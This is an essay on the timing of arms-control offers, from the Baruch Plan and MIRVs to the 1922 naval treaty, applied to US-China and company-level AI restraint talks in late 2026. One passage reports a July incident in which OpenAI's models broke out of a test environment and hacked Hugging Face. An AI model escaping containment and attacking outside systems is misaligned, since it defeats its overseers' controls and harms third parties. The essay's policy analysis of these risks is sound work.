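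Stimson argued that the Soviet Union would get the bomb in any case, and that its attitude at that point mattered more than how soon it happened. He warned that if the Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to catch up. He admitted that an early approach was a gamble, since it might help them produce bombs a little sooner.

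In a paper he gave Truman in July, Stimson had suggested exploring how the American head start could push the Soviet Union towards political freedom. By September he had decided that demanding reform would cause resentment in Moscow and make reform less likely.

After a cabinet meeting on 21 September, Truman asked those present for their views, and one of them agreed thoroughly with Stimson's advice in a reply that the State Department's *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* reproduces. But Truman did not make the direct offer, and the United States took the question to the United Nations instead. Stimson had considered it most important that the proposal come from the United States alone, and he expected the Soviet government to ignore a debate among many small countries.

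The American offer came nine months after Stimson's memorandum. On 14 June 1946, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium, and license the rest (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). His plan built on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had submitted to Truman in March. It was meant to make checking simple, because a country would be in violation just by having its own enrichment plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

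Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge only after the system of control was working and the punishments were fixed. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought that left too little time for debate.

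Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing stocks, an offer Ambassador Smith (1946) relayed to Washington. In November, Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection, but under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then blocked it with its veto in the Security Council. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the plan had failed by early 1947.

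The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test and three years after Baruch spoke. The American lead had lasted only as long as Stimson's lowest estimate.

### Whether timing or terms sank the Baruch Plan

The two proposals put the same steps in opposite orders, and each would have required the rival government to make itself vulnerable first and trust the other side to follow. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have halted its programme and let outsiders survey its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before inspectors could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

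Baruch's terms made this harder. According to the Carnegie Endowment, his provision for automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Time magazine reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Truman was no more flexible. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, he refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

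The evidence from Moscow suggests that milder terms would have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an introduction to documents from Stalin's files, dates his crash programme to build the bomb to August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely, but the Wilson Center cautions that this doesn't show they thought an agreement possible, or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped them do that. They accepted inspection partly because a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak without it.

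Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had defended the refusal, so his recollections may be biased, but the date of the crash programme supports the first one.

Baruch's failure does not prove Stimson wrong, because the 1946 offer differed from Stimson's in date, forum and terms. Stimson's outline, however, did not say how each side would check that the others had stopped work, and Truman's demand for guarantees would have raised that question within weeks. Most likely, the terms determined how the 1946 talks failed, but the Soviet decision to catch up meant they would probably have failed on any terms. Stalin had little to lose by refusing, because Truman did not threaten to stop the Soviet programme by force and waiting would end the American monopoly.

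### A rival that waited for parity

Nearly twenty years later the Soviet Union did much the same with missiles. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's government proposed a freeze on strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, rejected it because it would have made American superiority permanent. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the talks through American archives.

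Johnson tried again in January 1967. The United States then had 1,054 intercontinental missile launchers, and American officials expected the Soviet Union to have no more than about 550 by mid-1968. The Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, agreed to talks in principle, but when he met Johnson that summer in Glassboro, New Jersey, he changed the subject whenever Johnson raised strategic arms. According to Kieninger, Kosygin had no authority to bargain, and the Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had reached parity.

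In June 1968 Kosygin signalled that he was ready for talks. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August and then the change of US president delayed them until November 1969. The agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The Soviet Union, which had refused a freeze when it was behind, accepted this one when it was ahead in launchers.

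A laggard that expects to catch up can therefore hold out for years and get better terms. The launcher figures overstate the Soviet gain, however, because by 1972 the United States had put several warheads on many of its missiles. It had also chosen to stop adding launchers, so its lead would have shrunk even without talks.

### The ban the United States did not offer

Those extra warheads gave the United States a new lead. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and put them into service in 1970. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own in 1974.

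MIRVs could double or triple the number of American warheads without new missiles, and they could overwhelm a missile defence. They also made a crisis more dangerous, because a few accurate missiles could destroy many of the other side's missiles in their silos. The side that fired first would therefore have a large advantage.

In the spring of 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would later lead the American negotiators, proposed to "stop where we are". Both countries would freeze their launchers and ban MIRVs and missile defences. He reasoned that neither needed more weapons because each could already retaliate after any attack. A freeze would end the rapid Soviet building of missiles, and a ban on Soviet defences would remove the main justification for American MIRVs. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each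 of its large SS-9 missiles, so that 400 of them could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the American silos.

The opportunity was also limited in time, because outsiders could check a ban from a distance only until one side finished its flight tests. Satellites and radar could detect the tests, but afterwards only an inspection could distinguish a missile with several warheads from one with a single warhead, and the Soviet Union refused such inspections. By June 1969 the Americans had flown seven MIRV tests of their Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more over the following year.

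Nixon forbade Smith to make the proposal. He wanted to keep a lead in quality now that the lead in numbers was gone, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned him that a pause in testing would limit his options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon also tied progress on arms control to Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, much as Stimson had once considered using the bomb to win political reforms. Moscow had limited influence over North Vietnam, and this condition led to deadlock.

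In April 1970 the Americans proposed a MIRV ban, mainly because Congress was pressing for one. It would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union countered with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no inspections. Each proposal allowed the step its own side needed. The Americans were well advanced in testing and could have stored finished weapons, while the Soviet Union still needed to test. Kieninger concludes that the White House designed its proposal to be unacceptable.

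In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His deputy put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. After 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. If the American total had stayed the same, a lead of 2,200 would have lasted a little over four years at that rate.

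The terms on offer got worse as well. *The Detente Dilemma*, a first-person account in Time apparently by Kissinger, says the Americans had considered a limit of 1,000 Soviet missiles with MIRVs intolerable in 1974. The next agreement set the ceiling at 1,200. The account blames the delay on American domestic quarrels and on an unexplained Soviet decision that the time was not right. The result, according to an official Defense Department history, was that a couple of hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could destroy America's best land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

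Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) gives 3 December 1974 as the date of the press briefing where Kissinger said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully." Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, doubts that he was being candid. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon writes that Kissinger and his colleagues knew warhead numbers would soar and silos would become vulnerable, and judged this better than giving up MIRVs. An official advisory committee had told them that they could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors. In Krepon's view, both they and the hardliners in Moscow wanted freedom of action.

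Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, defended MIRVs in 1985 as the only affordable answer to Soviet missile building while Congress was hostile to military spending. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban them the key decision of the negotiation and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted Nixon could have pushed both a MIRV ban and sharp limits on missile defence through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. The harm may have been smaller than it looked. Pavel Podvig, in a 2008 research note that Kieninger cites, disputes that the Soviet build-up ever opened the "window of vulnerability" that Americans feared.

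This case shows most clearly what a leader can lose by holding on to its lead. The American lead was gone within a decade, and the Soviet version of the weapon was more threatening. Nobody knows whether the Soviet leaders would have accepted a serious offer of a ban, because the only ban the Americans proposed came with conditions the Soviets were sure to reject. The Soviet counter-proposal in 1970 suggests that they wanted to test the weapon before any ban.

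### A defence programme traded away

The same negotiators did give up one American programme, the Safeguard missile defence system. The Soviet Union had begun building missile defences around Moscow in 1966, and Johnson responded with a limited system. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, a modified version meant mainly to protect American missile sites. Safeguard was to have 12 sites and several hundred interceptors. That August it survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

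The Soviet Union wanted to avoid a costly race to build missile defences, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two sites, which the two governments later reduced to one. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points in favour of the agreements, concedes that Congress would not have funded all of Safeguard, the American ABM system. The United States therefore gave up defences it probably could not have finished in exchange for a permanent limit on Soviet defences.

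The talking points also recommended comparing the deal with what the country would face without one, not with an ideal agreement. By that standard, they called the deal a success because it interrupted Soviet programmes without restricting American MIRVs.

American support for the Safeguard missile defence programme was fading, so the programme was worth more as a concession in 1972 than it would have been after Congress had cut it. The Soviet leaders could not be sure that Congress would cut it. They might still have worried that the Americans would build something better later, and a limit on both sides removed that worry.

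The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Equal limits probably helped, since neither government had accepted an inferior share that it would want to revise later. But the treaty did not slow the race in offensive weapons. Americans had justified MIRVs as a way to get through Soviet defences, but kept them after those defences were gone because MIRVs also offset the growing number of Soviet missiles. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

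### An offer at peak leverage

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 came closest to an offer made at the height of a lead. The United States had 15 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) under construction, more than any other country, and would have had the strongest modern fleet within a few years. Britain was in debt after the First World War, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy.

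On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference by proposing that the great naval powers stop building capital ships for ten years. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, including all 15 under construction, and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped too. The remaining fleets would have a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan.

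Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of American strength, not 60%. But the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, did not believe Japan could win a building race with the United States. Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for an American and British promise not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. The countries signed the treaty on 6 February 1922.

American codebreakers had been reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if he held firm. Few leaders have known so precisely the least a rival would accept. His own position was weaker than it looked, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships he offered to scrap. He secured a binding ratio while the other navies still took seriously a lead that Congress might not have funded.

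The bargain held for most of its term, although rivalry moved into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A 1930 treaty extended the limits to cruisers and smaller ships, and gave Japan close to 70% in some classes. It also provoked the nationalist anger behind the attack on Prime Minister Hamaguchi. The United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, while Japan had built almost up to its limits, so the gap in actual strength was smaller than the treaty ratios allowed.

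In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. At new talks in London it demanded equal limits for all, and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

This partly fits the commitment problem, since Japan asked for more once it was stronger. But American industry was still far larger than Japan's, and by 1940 Congress had approved a fleet that Japan could not match. Changes in who governed Japan and in what its rulers wanted after the conquest of Manchuria in 1931 explain its exit at least as well as a shift in power does. The treaty's end date also made leaving easy. Even so, the offer of 1921 limited battleships for almost 15 years, far longer than the American lead in construction would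 probably have lasted without funding.

### Why nonproliferation deals come early or late

Single cases cannot separate timing from everything else, so a comparison across many negotiations is useful. Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), asked when a state can persuade another to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Their theory gives four results:

- A deal is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one.
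- Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between.
- A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, and the threat behind it is immediate conflict, whereas only sanctions back an early deal.
- A state that expects a late deal will refuse an early one and continue its programme to get the better terms.

They tested these predictions against the historical record of negotiations over nuclear programmes and found support for them.

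An earlier model by Bas and Coe helps explain the gap in the middle. In their model, the watching state cannot see exactly how far the programme has got, and without a deal it attacks only when a weapon seems imminent. Until then, the outcome depends on when the programme happens to advance and when the other side discovers it. A state with a half-finished programme is therefore in little immediate danger of attack, and it is also too far along for sanctions to deter it easily.

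The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea was a late deal. Fortune (2017) lists the terms. North Korea shut down one reactor, stopped building two larger ones, gave up stocks of nuclear material and admitted international inspectors. In return, the United States promised to supply oil and modern reactors that are harder to use for weapons, gave assurances that it would not attack, and held out the prospect of full diplomatic relations. The package was generous for a poor country with one working reactor.

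The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the deal with restraining North Korea for almost a decade, at a time when the country was close to being able to build a bomb. According to estimates cited by Fortune, a programme at full speed could have produced hundreds of kilograms more plutonium without the deal. Both judgements come from supporters of diplomacy, but the reactors did halt, and inspectors monitored them. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a separate uranium programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

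If a leader is willing to offer more later, its rival may reject the offer it makes now. In the earlier worked example, the laggard accepted 26 points today only because it expected a race if it refused. If it expected a better offer later, it would wait. The Soviet Union waited in this way over the freeze proposed in 1964, although American negotiators had not promised better terms.

Early offers can still work, and Spaniel (2019) describes when. In his model, a rising state decides whether to pay for a nuclear programme. If the programme costs too much, or the declining state would credibly fight a preventive war, the rising state doesn't build and no concessions are needed. Otherwise, the declining state immediately offers concessions worth as much as the programme would be, and the rising state accepts at once. These deals last because the rising state would have reason to build if the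 concessions stopped. An early offer must therefore include most of what the rival would gain by catching up. The American offers of 1946 and 1964 fell well short of that.

Spaniel's condition is also hard to meet when a rival has already paid for its programme. Stalin had started his nuclear programme before he received any offer, and Chinese AI companies have already trained strong models.

### How far the cases resemble AI

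The American lead in AI is much shorter than any of these. The atomic monopoly and the MIRV lead each lasted about four years, against an estimated six months for AI models. Governments also negotiate slowly. The vote on Baruch's proposals came 15 months after Stimson's memorandum, and a signed missile agreement came eight years after a freeze was first proposed. Nixon's government needed ten months to settle its opening position. Of these negotiations, only the naval conference would have finished within a six-month lead. It took 12 weeks from proposal to signature, and Hughes had prepared the list of ships in advance.

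Compliance was easier to check with ships, which nobody can hide in a shipyard for long. Atomic weapons need uranium, and Baruch called control of raw materials the keystone of his plan. The nearest equivalent to uranium for AI is chips, but a laggard can improve its models on the chips it already has. The MIRV is a closer match for AI because its important feature was invisible from outside, and a ban could be verified only until testing finished. An AI leader may face a similar deadline if developers learn to get dangerous abilities from much less computing power.

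Rivals could also copy AI technology, as they copied nuclear technology. Soviet spies obtained much of the American bomb design, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which took years. A rival could run stolen AI weights immediately on any suitable computers.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe note that many proposals for international control started from the fact that atomic energy was both a weapon and a source of power. AI's dual nature is stronger, since the same models do office work and find software flaws. A ban on battleships, by contrast, took nothing away from civilian life. The American government also owned every atomic bomb and plant in 1946, so Baruch could promise to hand them over, whereas private companies own the leading AI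 models.

The dangers also differ, because a larger stock of bombs or ships threatened people only if a government used it, deliberately or by mistake, whereas building AI could itself cause a catastrophe that harms the leader. The atomic monopoly also ended without giving the United States control of the world. An AI leader that expects superintelligence to settle the contest permanently has far more reason to hold on to its lead than Truman had.

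The table has only six entries, all of them about offers that the United States made or decided not to make. Three come from a single long negotiation with the same rival, so they are not independent. In the two agreements that lasted longest, on battleships and missile defence, Congress was unwilling to pay for the weapons that the government traded away, so tight budgets may explain these deals as well as the timing of the offers does.

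Bas and Coe's comparison covers more negotiations, but in those a nuclear-armed state, or allies of one, tried to keep another state from getting its first bomb. The stronger side did not have to limit itself, whereas a restraint deal in AI would require the leader to stop too. The naval treaty is the only case here in which a clear leader agreed to that, since neither side had a clear lead in missile defence.

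## The offers open to AI leaders in late 2026

By early December 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in a year, with AI on the agenda. The heads of two leading AI companies had called for slower development, but nobody had signed a restraint deal. The American government and the leading companies still have to decide what to offer, and both have much less time than Truman or Nixon had.

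### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi held a summit in Beijing in May, the month Bessent credited the American lead for China's interest in guardrails. Officials from the two countries discussed AI and trade the weekend before a second summit, in Washington in September. Bessent called these talks "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described them as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Joe Biden's government had held one with China in 2024.

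On the morning of the 24 September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi used the summit to urge safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The next night the White House published a fact sheet, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. They would also meet again by November and open a channel for reporting serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count.

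In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad.

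Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

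The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no date and did not say what they would contain or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent meanwhile told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

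Bessent also described the military understanding in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to launching a "major military operation". Under the second version, an AI could still choose targets once a person had started the operation.

None of these steps limits the development of AI on both sides.

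| Date | Step | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Dialogue and incident channel | None |
| 16 November | American rule on remote access to chips | Slows China only, without its consent |
| 19 November | Spoken understanding on military decisions | None, because it covers only use |
| 20 November | Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" | None so far |

Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to come, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up much of their time, since their countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

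Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an AI safety pact at the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, he is expected to start private talks in Miami but make no substantive move there. An AI leader about six months ahead cannot assume it will still lead when the Manchester summit opens.

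### What Beijing suspects and what it asks for

Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for AI talks, which many observers took to be Beijing's own. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, discusses them in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). First, the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition. Second, the United States should prove that its rules bind its own companies before it asks China to restrict models and disclose risks. CCTV singled out Anthropic and suggested that Washington investigate such companies and require outside audits.

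Both conditions reflect a suspicion that safety talks may serve to hold China back. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, similarly argued in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks support this reading. On the day he praised the military understanding, he said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China's foreign and commerce ministries had also just objected to the chip rule, which came three days before the presidents met.

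The same Global Times article calls three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. The Soviet Union rejected the missile freeze proposed in 1964 for much the same reason. If Beijing applies this reasoning to AI, it will refuse a freeze at today's levels but might consider a ceiling that both China and the United States could reach.

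Xi has also indicated what China might want in return. In July he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said its development should not be one country's "solo performance". He was appealing to developing countries as much as to Washington, so this is only weak evidence of a bargaining position.

CCTV's second condition gives the United States an easy way to test whether China is stalling. The Center for American Progress considers the condition mostly met already. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. The federal government has also restricted releases of American models, but it keeps its framework for those restrictions secret. If Washington published the framework and Beijing responded with another objection, that would be evidence of stalling.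 If Beijing instead moved on to what counts as a genuine threat, the two sides could negotiate that definition.

China may have its own reasons to want restraint. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, and that an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Party probably believes it can control Chinese laboratories, so it would worry most about an American company rushing out a model under competitive pressure. This is an American inference about Chinese thinking, though Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI are consistent with it.

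### Widening the lead before bargaining

Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a serious offer would be wasted on Beijing today. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that China's priority is to avoid falling further behind, and that it will not accept limits on catching up while it believes it can. He recalls that at the 2024 dialogue the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

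McGuire therefore recommends talking with China only about safety while tightening export controls as far as possible. He estimates the American lead at eight months and thinks controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He says China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, but can still buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. If the gap were wide and growing, he argues, Beijing would see even modest limits on American AI as a gain, and would keep a deal for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

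His plan addresses the commitment problem, because a laggard that is falling behind won't be able to demand better terms later. But it takes time, since a lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the laggard stops completely. Going from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and going to 24 would take at least 16. If China kept advancing at half the American pace, reaching an 18-month lead would take 20 months, until about August 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

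Chip controls may also be too weak on their own. Suppose, in Gan's constant-speed formula, that China is eight months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Even if controls stopped its own research entirely, copying would keep it within about 14 months of the leader. To get an 18-month lead, the United States could halve China's own research and also cut its rate of copying by about 40%. The formula may understate the effect of chip controls, because a laggard needs computing power to use what it copies. McGuire's figures still require a crackdown on distillation and theft as well as on chips.

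The historical record does not clearly favour McGuire either. Moscow refused American offers in 1946 and 1964, when the United States was far ahead, and waited to catch up. McGuire points to 1963, when the two countries agreed on a crisis hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States was ahead then too, but he credits the crisis, not the lead, for the agreements.

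American policy in November was close to McGuire's advice. The dialogue is narrow, and the Commerce Department closed one of the loopholes he had named. But Washington still licenses sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, and the administration has not said how large a lead would be enough to start bargaining. Without such a target, it could keep trying to widen the lead and never make an offer.

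### Negotiating the pace now

The Center for American Progress made the opposite case before the September talks. It mainly argues that research on controlling AI needs time more than it needs chips, energy or money, and that the two governments can help create that time. It thinks companies and other groups may not work on ways to slow down until Washington or Beijing treats the idea as a real possibility. In its view, the two sides don't need to trust each other as long as both understand how much they could lose.

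It also identified a weakness in the official American position. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the only reason not to pause, a Chinese agreement to pause would remove it. Bessent was predicting China's response to an offer the United States had not publicly made.

The think tank did not expect a treaty and asked for five smaller results, only some of which have followed.

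| Proposal | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| An emergency line for urgent safety concerns | Agreed, but with no public list of incidents that count |
| A definition of a genuine security threat | None announced |
| A working group on slowing the most advanced development | A dialogue on risks, benefits and testing |
| Open publication of research on controlling AI | None announced |
| A presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | Xi has called for human control and Trump has announced guardrails, but neither has endorsed pacing |

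The missing definition matters most because an incident channel is of limited use if each side decides for itself what to report, and a pause needs an agreed trigger. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of American and Chinese experts who already meet at universities and think tanks to discuss shared dangers. This network could draft a definition without committing either government.

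Washington could also change Beijing's view of the danger by sharing evidence. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, recommends showing China honestly what American developers are observing. Her example is a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress proposes opening the talks with a technical briefing on the incident. Few other disclosures would reveal as much about unreleased American models, but a briefing detailed enough to convince Chinese experts might also help them copy the models' skills.

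An early offer also has drawbacks, which the think tank discusses less. If the United States stresses how frightened it is, its threat to keep racing becomes harder to believe. China could also use the talks to complain about chip controls, as McGuire says it did in 2024. A private American proposal with a deadline would limit both problems.

### Regulating at home and then inviting China

Kokotajlo currently advises the United States to limit its own companies first and then ask China to match the limits. 80,000 Hours' summary of his interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists some first steps. The government could cap the share of computing power that companies spend on research, for example at 20%, leaving 80% for serving customers. It could also track chips, protect whistleblowers and build its own expertise. None of these measures requires another country's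 agreement, and several would make a later deal easier to verify.

How much this would hurt the leader depends on how much of China's progress is copied. Suppose American rules halve the speed of American progress and China is six months behind. In Gan's constant-speed formula, a laggard that would need 12 months to catch a halted leader also slows down, because it has less to copy. After a year, its catch-up time would have fallen to 8.2 months. With Gan's baseline burden of monitoring and one month to restart, a joint pause requires a catch-up time of at least 7.9 months, so the United States would have about 14 months to persuade China to join.

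The same policy would be far more dangerous for Washington if China needed only eight months to catch up. After a year, China's catch-up time would have fallen to 3.3 months, too short for a pause, and China would overtake the United States in less than three years. Neither calculation includes growth in China's stock of chips, which would shorten these times further. Going first is therefore reasonable if the leader knows that its rival mostly copies, but otherwise it is a serious gamble.

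The United States has already begun limited domestic regulation. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The administration's voluntary framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American companies have accepted delays that their Chinese competitors have not. These measures restrict releases but not training, so a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. A domestic rule that slowed training would be a much better test of Kokotajlo's idea.

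### What the United States could offer in Miami

Two weeks is too short to negotiate a pause but long enough to propose one that would start later. Trump could offer a common ceiling on the most dangerous capabilities, set slightly above what American models can do now. Each country would keep developing AI below it. Experts from both sides would have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to define those capabilities and design checks on compliance. The limit would take effect once both governments accepted the checks.

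A ceiling would address China's likely objection to a freeze, because Chinese companies could keep advancing until they reached the ceiling. The American lead would shrink after American companies reached it, but the lead will probably shrink anyway, and the United States would get a verified limit in return. Washington would lose some bargaining power during the six months of preparation unless the two presidents fixed the main terms at the start.

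Whether such a ceiling could hold depends on how long China would need to catch up. If it needs 12 months, Gan's model allows a pause with the monitoring it assumes. If it needs 7.6 months, the United States would have to discover a breakout and be able to restart within about three weeks. American officials should therefore use the preparation period both to design inspections and to find out how much Chinese developers copy.

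Chips are the hardest part of the offer. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, but the chip rule is among Beijing's main complaints. Licences for advanced chips would suit a deal that rewards restraint in stages, since Washington can refuse the next licence if China breaks the terms. But Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chips, though he thinks these are many years behind. Trump has said that China would make chips itself if Americans would not sell them. The more chips China makes, the less an American licence is worth as a concession, so if Washington is ever going to offer one, it has a reason to do so early.

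Trump's beliefs are the main obstacle. At his press conference on 20 November, he said the United States was first and China second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins." A president who thinks he is ahead and that the winner takes everything has little reason to accept a shared ceiling, unless he also thinks the race could end in disaster. He did say the same day that the technology "may be too super".

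Even a refused offer would be informative. Washington never made Moscow a serious offer to ban multiple warheads, so it never learned whether a ban was possible. Washington now says that China will not pause, but it has not publicly proposed terms for a pause. It would lose little by testing that claim with a private proposal in Miami. China may well refuse, but the case for widening the lead would then rest on evidence rather than a guess.

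### What the companies have offered one another

The gap between the leading companies is smaller than the gap between the two countries, and any one of the companies can lose its place within months. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

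Anthropic's policy has the same logic as the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. This makes sense for a company that expects a less careful rival to take its place. But the policy promises the least restraint when the race is closest, which is when racing is most dangerous in the model. A follower that wanted Anthropic to pause would have to fall back first, and could not be sure that Anthropic would then pause.

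The companies became more willing to discuss a joint slowdown over the summer. More than 1,300 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. After the hacking incidents in July, both companies paused training of new models and largely resumed once they strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic then said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow down as needed. The Center for American Progress observed that neither company had committed to a lasting pause.

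On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match that commitment.

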